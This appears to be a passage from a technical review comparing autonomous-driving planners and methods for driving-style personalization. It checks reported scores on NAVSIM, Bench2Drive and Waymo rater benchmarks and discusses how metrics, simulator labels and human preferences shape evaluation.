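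Jiao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The aggressive row in the main results has the same NC, DAC, TTC and comfort scores as the balanced row in the style comparison, so they may have mixed up some figures. Variation between training runs could also explain the difference.

### Errors in the style comparison

Three of the five PDMS values in the style comparison are higher than their sub-scores allow. For the learned weights, the bound on average scores gives a limit of

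(5 × 76.5 + 5 × 88.2 + 2 × 91.7) / 12 = 83.9

but the reported value is 87.2. That number is also the conservative setting's EP, so it may be a copying error.

The conservative and comfort-focused values, reported as 93.5 and 94.0, are too high by a smaller margin. The same formula gives upper limits of 93.46 and 93.96, and rounding could account for differences that small. However, these limits are too generous, because trajectories that leave the road score 0, yet each adds at least 2/12 to the average in the formula since comfort is 100 throughout. Subtracting this lowers the limits to about 93.3 and 93.7. The balanced and aggressive values are possible, as are both values in the main results.

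Despite these errors, the aggressive sub-scores still give a higher PDMS than the conservative ones if failing trajectories score similarly on the other criteria in both settings.

The weights themselves are also uncertain, because Jiao and colleagues list them in two ways:

| Setting | Weights in the text: NC, DAC, EP, TTC, C | Weights in the table: safety, efficiency, comfort, ego progress, collision avoidance |
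|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Aggressive | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Comfort-focused | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |

The weights in the text and the table do not match, even if the criteria are reordered. The text gives DAC a weight of 0.2 in every setting, but in the table the weight of every criterion varies. They also differ on whether comfort has more weight in the conservative setting or the aggressive one. Both shift weight from safety to progress for aggressive driving, but another team could not reproduce the settings from the paper alone.

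### Why learning the weights failed

The learned weights produced a planner that scored lower on every criterion than imitation learning alone. Jiao and colleagues attribute this "reward collapse" to the shift toward losses that are easy to reduce. They count comfort and progress among the criteria that are easy to improve, while safety requires more complicated changes to a trajectory.

Suppose the losses are 0.02 for comfort, 0.05 for progress and 0.11 for safety. With equal weights, the weighted average is 0.06. Putting all the weight on comfort lowers it to 0.02, even though the car drives no better. An optimizer that can change both the driving and the weights will shift the weight to comfort unless something prevents it.

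The explanation does not fully fit the results, because comfort and progress (EP) also fell, to 91.7 and 76.5, even though training supposedly favored them. One possible reason is that almost every trajectory passes the comfort test, so when comfort has most of the weight, all candidates get nearly the same reward, which provides little signal for reinforcement learning. Jiao and colleagues do not report the weights the planner learned, which would help test either explanation.

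### Candidates, front and final choice

A style setting can change which trajectories the generator proposes, which of them stay on the Pareto front, or which one the car follows.

Changing only the weights used for the final choice does not affect the Pareto front, because dominance does not depend on them. The front changes only if the candidates or their predicted sub-scores change, or if developers change how they compare candidates, for example by adding a criterion or ranking the criteria by priority.

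The earlier steps therefore limit which trajectories the final weights can favor. In the example with six candidates, pass-or-fail scores removed the cautious candidates A and B from the front, so the planner would select C even with a very high weight on safety.

EvaDrive's weights appear in the training losses of both networks, so they can change the candidate trajectories and, through the predicted sub-scores, the Pareto front. They may also affect the final choice. Jiao and colleagues report scores only for the selected trajectories, so the results do not show at which of these stages the difference in progress arises.

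When a passenger switches styles during a ride, new weights for the final choice take effect immediately. Changing the weights in a training loss instead requires training a separate network for each style, unless the network receives the weights as an input. Jiao and colleagues could separate the effects by keeping the candidates fixed and changing only the final weights.

### DrivoR: reweighting the same candidates

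DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, allows a change of style through the final choice alone, because developers can reweight its predicted sub-scores without retraining. For NAVSIM v1, DrivoR selects by the standard PDMS formula. For version 2, the paper uses other weights, and in its general formula the weights for NC, DAC and driving direction (DDC) act as exponents:

NC¹⁰ × DAC¹³ × DDC⁶ × (15·EP + 14·TTC + 2·C) / 31

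The paper calls the result a safety-oriented agent. The planner is cautious because the exponents turn a small predicted risk into a large penalty. A trajectory with a predicted NC of 0.99 loses about 10% of its score instead of 1%. Progress still has more weight than in PDMS, at 48% of the bracket compared with 42%.

In the earlier example with two trajectories, a planner that selects by PDMS accepted a collision risk of up to 4.3% for 10 more points of progress, while the safety-oriented formula lowers that limit to 0.5%. Prediction errors also have a larger effect under this formula, where an error of 0.01 in predicted NC matters about as much as 20 points of progress.

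According to the paper, the safety-oriented agent does better on safety and comfort but makes less progress than the version for NAVSIM v1. The paper shows this only in a chart, without exact values. The comparison may also reflect a difference in training, since the final v1 planner trains for 25 epochs on a larger set of scenes and the final v2 planner trains for 10. The developers tuned the five weights on seven scenes, which are too few to determine them reliably. Some of these scenes also belong to the navhard test set, though the benchmark's authors approved this use.

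The paper also changes the candidates by training the generator on an accelerated copy of the human trajectory as well as the original. The copy compresses a longer stretch of the recorded drive into the usual planning time. Training on both raises PDMS on the validation scenes from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowers EPDMS on the seven scenes from 39.4 to 37.8. According to the paper, this is because version 1 rewards progress, while version 2 starts the car from disturbed positions where it needs to recover carefully.

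Results on navhard suggest that caution helps there, although the planners differ in other ways too. RAP-DINO, which has a much larger image network than DrivoR, scores almost the same on version 1 (93.8 PDMS against 93.7) but lower on navhard (39.6 EPDMS against 48.3). In navhard's second stage, RAP-DINO has an EP of 86.9 and an NC of 83.2, while DrivoR, which drives more slowly, has 70.0 and 90.2. Less progress is not always better, however, since with additional simulated training data DrivoR's EP in that stage rises to 75.7 and its total score to 54.6.

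### Styles between two examples

Developers can provide examples of two driving styles, instead of choosing a weight for each criterion, and let a method generate the range of styles between them. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) presents such a method, ParIRL. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behavior, so developers don't have to write one.

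ParIRL first infers a separate reward function for each style, then searches for new reward functions between them. The distances from a new function to the two existing ones should add up to the distance between those two, which is the smallest sum possible. This target places the new function between the existing ones, and ParIRL keeps it close to one of them. It learns a driving policy for each new function and repeats the process to fill the remaining gaps. Finally, it trains a single diffusion model that takes the desired mix of styles as an input.

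Imitating a mix of the two sets of examples works less well, because the policy tends toward an average of the actions. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on a simple car-control task with a trade-off between speed and energy use. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates (larger is better). Standard inverse reinforcement learning on mixed data reached 5.01, ParIRL 5.37, and ParIRL with the diffusion model 5.89. A method with access to the true rewards reached 6.06.

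In the CARLA simulator, the car drives slowly and stays in its lane in the "comfort" examples, while it accelerates and overtakes in the "sport" examples. ParIRL generated policies between these two styles, and the ones closer to sport drove faster and made more lane changes, increasing from none to two. This is a demonstration rather than a test, because Kim and colleagues report no collision or completion rates for it. The examples came from CARLA's rule-based driver set to different maximum speeds, not from people.

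### Style weights as an input to the driving network

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained an agent that takes style weights as an input and outputs steering, throttle and braking ten times per second. The agent has no candidate set or Pareto front, so the weights act directly on its behavior.

The reward has a fixed core and four adjustable parts. The core covers basic driving, including route progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying the speed limit. The user weights only the other four:

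- Aggressiveness rewards strong acceleration and fast turning.
- Comfort penalizes jerk and abrupt changes in speed, steering and throttle.
- Speed rewards staying close to a target speed based on the speed limit.
- Efficiency rewards moderate speed with little throttle and acceleration.

The four weights add up to 1, so a stronger preference for one style takes weight from the other styles and not from basic driving. In EvaDrive, by contrast, the aggressive setting takes weight directly from safety. Even with the fixed core, a high style reward could still outweigh a core penalty.

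Surmann and colleagues also separate two meanings of aggressive driving that EvaDrive's setting combines under progress. In a right turn at a T-intersection, the vehicle reached higher speeds early under the speed setting, peaking at about 4.1 m/s. Under the aggressiveness setting, it slowed down in the turn but steered harder, with a peak sideways acceleration of 4.2 m/s². Under the comfort setting, it averaged about 2 m/s and reached only 0.9 m/s² sideways. NAVSIM's comfort test allows up to 4.89 m/s² sideways, so the aggressiveness and comfort turns would both pass that part of the test, even though the first had more than four times the sideways acceleration of the second.

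Surmann and colleagues varied each weight from 0 to 1 over 480 drives. A higher speed weight raised the average speed, and a higher comfort weight lowered both speed and jerk. A higher aggressiveness weight increased acceleration and jerk. A higher efficiency weight reduced acceleration without significantly changing speed, so the agent did not save energy simply by driving slowly.

The results do not show how safe each style is. Averaged over 540 weight vectors, the agent completed 57% of its routes and reached a driving score of 42 out of 100, which combines completion with penalties for collisions and other violations. There are no separate figures for each style, so the aggressive setting could crash far more often than the comfort setting. The agent also ignores traffic lights.

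### Trucks: weights on costs, with a safety filter

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes a similar agent trained to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. The agent chooses among eight actions, such as changing lanes, adjusting the desired speed by 1 m/s or setting the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Conventional controllers then carry out the action.

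All rewards are in euros, so they can be compared directly. Reaching the destination three kilometers away earns 4.41 euros, and a collision costs 1,000 euros. The driver's time costs 50 euros per hour, and electricity costs 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour. With equal weights, an additional one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision costs one euro, the same as 72 seconds of the driver's time. The user's weights multiply these amounts, so with a weight of 0.01 on safety and 0.5 on time, the same risk is equivalent to only about 1.4 seconds.

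A safety filter therefore blocks some actions regardless of the weights. It prevents the truck from leaving the outer lanes and allows a lane change only if there is enough space to the vehicle ahead in the current lane and to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. Without the filter, the Pareto front contained fewer collision-free policies. The filter covers only lane changes, while a standard car-following controller manages the distance to the vehicle ahead.

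To find the front, Pathare and colleagues ran the trained agent with 500 weight vectors and discarded those that led to a collision. The range of speeds among the remaining policies that always reached the destination became narrower in denser traffic:

| Traffic | Other vehicles within the 400 m window | Policies that always arrive | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17 | 19.0–23.0 m/s |
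| Medium | 7 | 11 | 19.4–22.1 m/s |
| High | 13 | 5 | 18.4–20.5 m/s |

The speed difference between the slowest and fastest of these policies shrinks from 4.0 to 2.1 m/s because surrounding vehicles limit the truck's speed regardless of the weights.

The front also includes policies that no operator would want. In medium traffic, the policy with the lowest energy cost averages 1.4 m/s and never arrives, but it stays on the front because no other policy uses less energy. The simulation's 200-step limit on each drive contributes to this result by capping the driver's cost at about 2.78 euros. Once a truck is too slow to arrive in time, slowing down further saves energy and adds almost no other cost.

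Pathare and colleagues tested each of the remaining policies in only five drives, which is limited evidence that they are safe. A policy that crashes in one of ten drives has a 59% chance of completing five without a collision. With 500 weight vectors to test, some unsafe policies could easily pass.

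## Evidence beyond the training metric: closed-loop driving and human preferences

CLOVER, HAD and AMPT learn from sub-scores computed with NAVSIM's rules, and NAVSIM then grades them by the same rules. Because the test scenes are new, a high score shows that a planner can apply the rules to unfamiliar traffic, but not that the rules measure good driving or that passengers would like the ride.

A planner that selects trajectories by its training metric can do poorly on criteria the metric omits. NAVSIM version 1 has no rule for extended comfort, for example, and when CLOVER selects by predicted PDMS alone, its extended comfort score is less than half that of TransFuser, which learns by imitation and never trains on the rules. CLOVER leads TransFuser by more than ten points on PDMS, but some of that lead may come from having trained on the metric used in the test.

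Better evidence has to come from outside the rules, either from tests in which other traffic reacts to the car or from people who judge the driving.

### Bench2Drive: traffic that reacts

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator with 220 routes and 44 types of interactive scenario. Its driving score is based on how much of each route the car completes, with penalties for collisions, red-light violations and other infractions. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without an infraction. Bench2Drive reports comfort separately, so a rough ride does not lower the driving score.

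The table's results for the first three planners come from Jiao and colleagues, and those for the others from *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.36% | 43.58 |
| DriveTransformer | 65.02 | 35.01% | 20.78 |
| EvaDrive, aggressive setting | 64.96 | 40.45% | 18.80 |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 67.27% | 33.67 |
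| HiP-AD | 86.77 | 69.09% | 19.36 |
| PersonaDrive, no style selected | 88.95 | 72.29% | 28.09 |

EvaDrive completes 89 routes cleanly and DriveTransformer 77, but their driving scores are almost equal. If a clean route scores 100, this is because EvaDrive averages about 41 on its other routes, while DriveTransformer averages about 46.

Jiao and colleagues describe EvaDrive's results as state of the art, but their own table shows a slightly lower driving score for EvaDrive than for DriveTransformer and does not include SimLingo or HiP-AD. Papers from 2026 report driving scores near 89, about 24 points above EvaDrive's. Not all of that gap comes from planner design, because Bench2Drive planners learn from different expert drivers. TCP-traj, an older planner, scores 59.90 with one expert and 49.30 with another, although the two versions also differ in training method.

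Jiao and colleagues tested only the aggressive setting on Bench2Drive, so their results don't show whether the conservative setting is safer when other cars react. They also measured the benefit of Pareto guidance only on NAVSIM, where it added half a point.

### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop results?

*NAVSIM* compared PDMS with the closed-loop score of the nuPlan simulator for a large set of planners. PDMS consistently tracked that score better than an older measure based on distance from the human path. But nuPlan's score uses similar criteria to PDMS, so some agreement was likely.

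*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) makes a more independent comparison, between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score. Across eight planners, the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means they put the planners in the same order. Distance from the human path does not correlate significantly with the driving score. This is good evidence that PDMS can separate weak planners from strong ones.

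Small differences in PDMS are weaker evidence of differences in closed-loop driving. SafeDrive scores three points higher than Hydra-NeXt on PDMS (91.6 against 88.6) but about seven points lower on Bench2Drive (66.77 against 73.86). Choosing Pareto targets instead of well-spaced, high-scoring ones raised CLOVER's PDMS by only 0.2, far too little to predict an improvement in closed-loop driving.

The correlation covers only eight planners, so a single exception can change it considerably. EvaDrive, which is not among the eight, would rank first on PDMS but no higher than sixth on driving score. Based on the published ranks, including it would reduce the correlation to 0.68 or lower.

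A new component can also help much more on one benchmark than on the other. *DriveMind* (2026) presents a planner that maintains and updates beliefs about the scene. Tracking these beliefs raised its PDMS on NAVSIM from 78.2 to 81.0 and improved its Bench2Drive results by substantially more. According to the paper, committing too early to a maneuver does more harm when the consequences affect the rest of the drive. NAVSIM cannot measure this harm well because it scores one plan at a time against replayed traffic.

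The most direct test is to train a planner on PDMS and then run it in closed loop. In the DriveReward experiments described earlier, this raised the Bench2Drive driving score considerably, so some of what the planner learns from the rules transfers to closed-loop driving, but the ride became much less comfortable.

### What "preference" means

The preference data for EvaDrive's reward model are simulator metrics, such as distance to obstacles and jerk, although Jiao and colleagues call the method "preference-aware". The developers use the weight vector to express what they want the car to prioritize. No person compares or rates trajectories. Jiao and colleagues consider this an advantage, because human rankings can be subjective and inconsistent while a simulator can measure driving directly.

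When systems do collect data from people, that data is often called a preference too, whether people drove as they usually do, acted out a style on request, judged whether a trajectory looked aggressive, or rated how good it was. People can do any of these without saying how they would like to be driven.

### TrajHF: learning from takeovers

TrajHF, by Li and colleagues, adapts a planner to a driving style. Its data collection starts from moments when drivers took control from an automated system. The developers sort these takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and use the classes to find similar situations in a large collection of recordings. They mark the frame where the relevant maneuver begins and check random samples by hand. The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

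Takeovers are valuable evidence because they come from people who disliked what their own car was doing. But training loses most of that information because the reward measures only how close a generated trajectory is to the recorded aggressive one. The planner therefore never learns which of two trajectories a person would prefer.

Li and colleagues used human judges in the test because distance errors could not show whether a planned trajectory overtook a cyclist or stayed behind. Five professional annotators compared trajectories from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fit the requested style. They rated the new trajectory better or equal in 75.2% of comparisons after reinforcement learning, against 65.3% after supervised training.

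This measure is seriously flawed because ties count in favor of the new planner, so an unchanged planner would score 100%. The 75.2% result means only that annotators preferred the old trajectory in about a quarter of cases. Li and colleagues also picked the 199 test clips by hand from cases where the original planner clearly missed the intended style, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Other measurements support the claim that the style changed. The average distance from the aggressive recordings fell by a quarter. The diversity score of the generated trajectories also fell, from 0.36 to 0.26, which would be a drawback for a planner that needs distinct alternatives on its Pareto front.

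*DriveDPO* (2025) criticizes TrajHF for aligning style without explicitly considering safety. TrajHF's published results support this criticism, because they include no collision rate for the planner after style training, and the NAVSIM score probably predates that training, as noted earlier.

### Drive My Way: recognizable drivers

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) adapts a planner to individual drivers. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove twenty CARLA scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turns each person's questionnaire into a vector, and another turns their driving data into a vector. Training brings the two vectors of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. The planner can then adapt to someone who has only answered the questionnaire.

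The planner also responds to spoken-style requests such as "I'm in a rush". For each request and scenario, a large language model proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, a preferred speed, and limits for time to collision and comfort. Experts review these values before they enter the reward. The drivers' own data shape the long-term profile, but the meaning of "aggressive" comes from the language model and the experts.

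Adjusting these weights widens the speed difference between aggressive and conservative instructions. With fixed weights, the car averages 7.86 m/s under aggressive instructions and 7.75 m/s under conservative ones. With adjusted weights, it averages 7.72 m/s and 6.18 m/s, respectively.

To test the personal profiles, Wang and colleagues asked ten evaluators to compare a driver's own recordings with the planner's driving and rate the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings for four drivers, two of whom were not in the planner's training data, were between 7.8 and 8.7. The adjustable-weights method by Surmann and colleagues received between 3.5 and 6.2. For each driver, an automatic classifier assigned the planner's driving to the correct group of drivers on 10 or 11 of 12 routes.

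The results on recognizability are good, although they are reported for only four drivers. But the evaluators rated resemblance, not whether they would want to ride in the car, so a planner that perfectly copied a bad driver would get the top rating.

### PersonaDrive: style on request

Srewa and colleagues asked 15 people to drive each of their assigned routes three times, once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. The order was random so that familiarity with a route would not be mistaken for a difference in style. The conservative instructions were to keep a low speed and yield whenever possible. The aggressive instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing, to tailgate and to cut off merging vehicles.

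PersonaDrive stores the recordings in a separate database for each style. At every step, it finds the two moments in the chosen database that most resemble the current scene and gives them to a vision-language model as examples of what to do next. To change style, it searches a different database and needs no retraining.

The examples also improve driving in general. With no style selected, PersonaDrive scores 88.95 on Bench2Drive. A version with the same additional training but no examples scores 85.08, almost the same as SimLingo, the planner PersonaDrive builds on.

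The table shows the change from the conservative to the aggressive style. SimLingo, which receives the style's name as text, is the comparison.

| Planner | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 7.21 → 7.66 | 5.29 → 5.39 | 26.99 → 18.61 | 78.18 → 78.56 |
| Drive My Way | 6.18 → 7.72 | 5.26 → 6.01 | 34.62 → 21.62 | 82.72 → 79.50 |
| PersonaDrive | 5.05 → 6.05 | 3.17 → 3.96 | 33.05 → 27.85 | 89.62 → 88.69 |

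In these tests a route ends at the first collision, unlike in standard Bench2Drive, so the driving scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

PersonaDrive's speed rises by 19.8% and its acceleration by 24.9%, while comfort falls by 15.7%. The human drivers' average speed rose much more, by 79%, from 9.8 mph under the conservative instruction to 17.5 mph under the aggressive one. The routes are different, but the planner seems to reproduce only part of the contrast in its examples.

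With the aggressive style, PersonaDrive's success rate falls by one percentage point, which is within the variation between SimLingo's own runs. Drive My Way's falls by 4.2 points, or about nine routes. The difference may reflect how each planner learned the style. PersonaDrive's examples come from people who were trying not to crash, whereas Drive My Way's aggressive reward gives more weight to efficiency and allows a shorter time to collision.

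PersonaDrive is mainly meant to provide varied traffic for simulations, and acted driving styles suit that purpose. They are less useful as a guide to what passengers want, because few people who ask for a sportier ride want the car to cut off merging vehicles.

### STAGE: comparisons without people

A method can also use the mathematics of human preference learning without asking anyone for a preference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, train a network to give each driving action a style value V, where higher means more aggressive. The network learns from pairs. If x is the situation and a the action, the probability that the first of two actions is the more aggressive one is

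P = exp V(x₁, a₁) / [exp V(x₁, a₁) + exp V(x₂, a₂)]

If the values are 1 and 0, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts V so that the predicted probabilities match the outcomes of the comparisons. Systems that learn from human rankings often use the same formula.

STAGE uses a scoring rule for aggressiveness to decide each comparison. Higher speed and more throttle raise the score. If another vehicle is within 20 meters, being closer to it and deviating from the lane also raise the score. Liu and colleagues take lane deviation as a sign of overtaking. They chose the rule to avoid the cost of human annotation, and note that users could replace it with human comparisons.

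Such a rule can score considerate driving as aggressive. For example, a car that moves over to leave more room for a stopped vehicle deviates from its lane, so the lane term could raise its aggressiveness score.

With STAGE, the user sets a slider between −1 and 1 during driving. In simulator examples, low values made the car wait behind slower traffic and high values made it overtake. Over 20 random scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 78.6% for a similar method with three fixed styles. Results varied widely between scenarios for both methods.

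Liu and colleagues also report that STAGE follows a human driver's changes in style more closely than the fixed-style method does. They measured this with STAGE's own style network, so the comparison has the same problem as grading a planner with the rules it trained on. They acknowledge that the same slider position can produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at an intersection, so drivers may have to keep adjusting it.

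### StyleDrive: a style-adjusted PDMS

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark for driving styles from almost 30,000 recorded scenes. Each scene gets one label from rules based on speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles, and a second from a vision-language model. The scene counts as aggressive if either label is aggressive, conservative if both are conservative, and normal otherwise. People review the borderline cases.

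The benchmark's score, SM-PDMS, leaves the collision and road-edge checks unchanged but adjusts the other criteria to the labeled style. Comfort limits are 20% tighter for conservative driving and 20% looser for aggressive driving. The progress target and the acceptable time to collision also depend on the style.

Hao and colleagues show why PDMS needs adjusting. Three planners that take a driving style as input had identical comfort scores under ordinary PDMS, but their scores differed by up to 0.59 points under SM-PDMS. The range of their progress scores also grew, from 3.3 to 7.6 points.

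They then compared DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates trajectories by diffusion, with a version that receives the style label:

| Version of DiffusionDrive | SM-PDMS |
|---|---|
| Without style input | 79.33 |
| With the labeled style of each scene | 84.10 |
| Always aggressive | 83.04 |
| Always normal | 83.52 |
| Always conservative | 83.90 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that style input brings the planner closer to human behavior. But a planner that ignores the style labels and drives conservatively in every scene keeps 4.6 of the 4.8 points gained, so the gain seems to come mainly from training with the labels and very little from choosing the right style. Hao and colleagues point out that the score does not penalize driving that is safer or smoother than the style calls for.

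This makes later results on the benchmark hard to interpret. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an SM-PDMS 3.9% higher than that of the strongest earlier planner. The gain could reflect a better match to the requested style or just safer driving.

Researchers commonly derive driving-style labels from a car's motion. For example, *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates two aggressiveness scores this way for its NAVSIM planner, one for speed and one for steering. Such labels describe how someone drove, but they cannot separate a driver's preferences from temporary circumstances, such as being late.

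### Why PDMS is a poor measure of style

Ordinary PDMS scores reveal little about driving style. *D³-MoE* (2026) presents a planner that scores 88.2 in its normal style, 85.5 in its conservative style and 80.9 in its aggressive style. The aggressive style fails more safety checks. In EvaDrive, however, the aggressive setting scores highest. "Aggressive" evidently describes different behavior in the two planners, and PDMS rewards progress only as long as the car passes the checks.

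*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that can scale and blend six driving styles. Its PDMS stays above 90 in all six and reaches 95.4 for the best blend. This shows that a planner can vary its style and still pass the NAVSIM checks, but PDMS does not measure which style the car is using. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a separate score that compares the car's motion with human driving data once the trajectory has met safety and task requirements.

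### Waymo's human ratings

Human ratings can also measure the overall quality of a trajectory instead of its style. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 4,021 rare and difficult driving situations recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Automatic filters selected 0.1% of about 6.4 million miles, and people then discarded roughly 70% of that selection. The scenes include construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, and vehicles cutting in.

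Expert raters scored three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10 for one moment in each scene. At least one of the three always scored above 6. A planner's rater feedback score (RFS) depends on how closely its output matches the trajectories raters scored highly. The final score is the average over eleven scene categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

Xu and colleagues give several reasons for using raters instead of PDMS:

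- PDMS needs the positions and future paths of all road users, which are hard to annotate for something like a flock of birds.
- It gives a score of 0 for leaving the drivable area, even if the car does so briefly to avoid a crash.
- It rewards comfort even in an emergency, when hard braking or swerving may be right.

The first two are strong objections. The third carries less weight, because comfort counts for little in PDMS compared with a collision.

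RFS compares a plan with only three rated trajectories, so a good plan unlike any of them may score poorly. Like NAVSIM, it scores a single plan without simulating how traffic would react. The raters are driving experts who assess recorded scenes without feeling the acceleration a passenger would.

Differences near the top are small. Among the ten best published results that *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists for the hidden test set, SimWAM scores 7.84 and FROST-Drive 7.856. Results on NAVSIM or Bench2Drive cannot replace results on this test, and Jiao and colleagues report no RFS for EvaDrive.

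### Which style passengers want

Much of this work assumes that people want a car to drive as they do. Liu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and argue that unfamiliar behavior reduces trust and makes drivers take over. The similarity ratings for Drive My Way depend on the same assumption.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues tested whether people want an autonomous car to share their driving style. Participants in the simulator study preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. They tended to choose the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also depended on the situation. Few people had ridden in an automated car at the time, so experience may since have changed what people want.

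If the finding holds, a car that copies a passenger's own driving is too aggressive for that passenger. Training on PDMS may make the mismatch worse, since EvaDrive's highest-scoring setting makes clearly more progress than human drivers.

A planner can also be too cautious for its driver, as in some of the takeovers in TrajHF. A fixed level of caution between the extremes is unlikely to suit everyone or every scene. To find out what people prefer, researchers would have to let them experience several versions of the same drive and choose between them. TrajHF and Drive My Way instead evaluate whether a trajectory fits a style or resembles how a particular driver drives.

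### Simulator labels or human labels

The main argument for simulator labels is scale. Hydra-MDP used the NAVSIM rules to label hundreds of millions of trajectories, while Waymo's public human ratings cover about 1,400. A simulator also gives the same trajectory the same score every time, and it can measure a near miss more precisely than a person watching a video. Li and colleagues concede that human annotations for TrajHF are subjective, inconsistent and expensive.

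Human labels can cover what the rules leave out or get wrong. A person can see that a car left the road to avoid a crash, or that it passed a cyclist legally but unpleasantly close. DriveReward's added criteria for legality and command following fill some of these gaps without human ratings, but they don't measure how a ride feels.

The two kinds of label could be combined by having the simulator check for collisions and road departures and having people compare only the trajectories that pass. CLOVER's candidate sets would suit this well, because on average about a third of the candidates tie at a perfect PDMS. A network could then use the same formula as STAGE to learn a passenger-preference score from these comparisons.

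Ego progress is currently the only graded criterion in NAVSIM, so among trajectories that pass every check, usually only the fastest stays on the Pareto front. Adding a graded score for human preference would let slower trajectories stay on the front if people liked them better. If 38 of 64 candidates passed every check and the two scores were independent, about four would remain instead of one. More would remain if passengers tended to dislike the fastest trajectories.
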